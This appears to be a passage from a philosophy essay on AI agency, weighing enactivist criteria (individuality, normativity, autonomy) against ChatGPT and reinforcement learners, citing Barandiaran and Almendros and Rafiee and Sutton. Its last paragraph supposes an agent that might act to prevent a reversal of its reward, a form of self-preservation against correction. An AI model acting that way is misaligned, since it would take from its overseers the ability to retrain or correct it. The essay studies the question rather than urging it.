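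Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions for agency from 2009 to ChatGPT. They concede that ChatGPT would easily qualify as having a mind if that meant drawing inferences from representations of the world. On that view, a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella is doing what a person does. They think this standard is too weak because an action needs a purpose of the agent's own, which is why reaching for a bicycle is an action and being blown into one by the wind is not.

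They find it hard even to say which thing to test for individuality. It could be the text the model is processing, the trained weights or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the text is about. None of these produces or maintains itself.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the measure of error that shaped the model came from its developers, and that nothing in the model starts to fail if it answers badly. They add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but never does otherwise. This second argument is no longer a good one, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to stop in the middle of a solution and check its work without being asked. They could correctly reply that training produced this habit too, but their objection would then depend on where the standard came from, not on whether the model can catch a mistake.

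The remaining condition is that the system be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros think language models meet it in part. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, but everything it writes becomes part of its next input, and developers can add memory, tools and plans. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and steers himself with notes and photographs. They thought it too early to say whether such systems could even pass for agents, since they were still far behind people on tests of long tasks. Models have improved greatly on long tasks since then, so this condition now counts against them less. But the improvement doesn't affect individuality or give the model a stake in the outcome.

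"Transforming Agency" concludes that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". Human purposes structure the tasks it performs, because people wrote the text it learned from and trained it for purposes of their own.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on biology. It compares a language model to a recording of court testimony. The recording and the witness may produce the same words, but only the witness is answerable to the rule that testimony should be true. Functionalists would count a model as an agent if it behaves like one. The paper replies that models stop behaving like agents in unfamiliar situations, under deliberate pressure and when objectives conflict. Those are real weaknesses, but people also give way under pressure, and such failures may become rarer with better training. They can't rule out that a system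 built by optimisation could be governed by a norm.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects to starting from human psychology, because researchers disagree about which mental capacities human norms require, and a definition based on those capacities could find norms only in machines that resemble humans. It proposes looking instead for regularities in how groups of AI agents behave. That seems a sensible way to study social norms, the paper's subject, but it can't settle whose goal an assigned reward is, because a group of agents could keep up a convention in which none of them had a stake.

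### Sutton's concession

In May 2026 Rafiee and Sutton granted much of what enactivists say about autonomy. They want AI researchers to take up four enactive ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. They think reinforcement learning is closer to these ideas than the rest of AI is, but warn that the resemblance is structural and doesn't make them equivalent.

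They apply their distinction between evaluating one's own behaviour and supplying the criteria for success to the autonomy of several kinds of system. A program that learns from labelled photographs does neither, since it can't tell whether an answer was right until somebody provides the label. A planning program that stacks blocks can check whether it has reached its goal, but only as a yes or no. A thermostat does better in one respect, because it continuously measures how far the room is from the target temperature.

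A reinforcement learner can also judge an action by its much later consequences, which Rafiee and Sutton consider an important part of what enactivists mean by normativity. But whoever writes the reward function still sets the criteria for that judgment, so Rafiee and Sutton think full autonomy has not been achieved.

Sutton can believe that an agent's standards are borrowed and still accept the argument of "Reward is enough", the 2021 paper he co-wrote, because that argument is about ability. The paper's pebble collector learns to drive and negotiate because those skills bring in pebbles, and the argument is the same whether or not pebbles matter to the agent. Similarly, people at DeepMind decided that winning counted, and this did not make AlphaZero any worse at Go.

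Rafiee and Sutton suggest one way in which autonomy might affect ability. Any two things are alike in countless respects, and, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, they hold that an agent's needs determine which likenesses matter. To a hungry squirrel, an acorn is like a hazelnut and unlike a round pebble. This is a good reason for an agent to have goals, but not much of a reason for the goals to be its own, because an agent assigned a reward for collecting pebbles would also learn which likenesses to look for.

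They end with open questions, including what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. The candidates they mention are the state of its battery, the integrity of its hardware, and its learned competence. A flat battery doesn't harm most robots, and an agent that had to look after its hardware would again be the robot with the fragile body. Learned competence is the least like biology and perhaps the easiest to try. Neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, so an agent might have to keep practising to retain its skills.

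Such an agent would have something like the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and Almendros find in people, provided that it practised because of the habits themselves and not because the designer had added a reward for practising. Reversing its reward would then threaten habits that its own activity had sustained. If the agent could foresee the reversal, it might try to prevent it, like Turner's imagined robot that leaves the reward button alone so that it will keep caring about rubbish.
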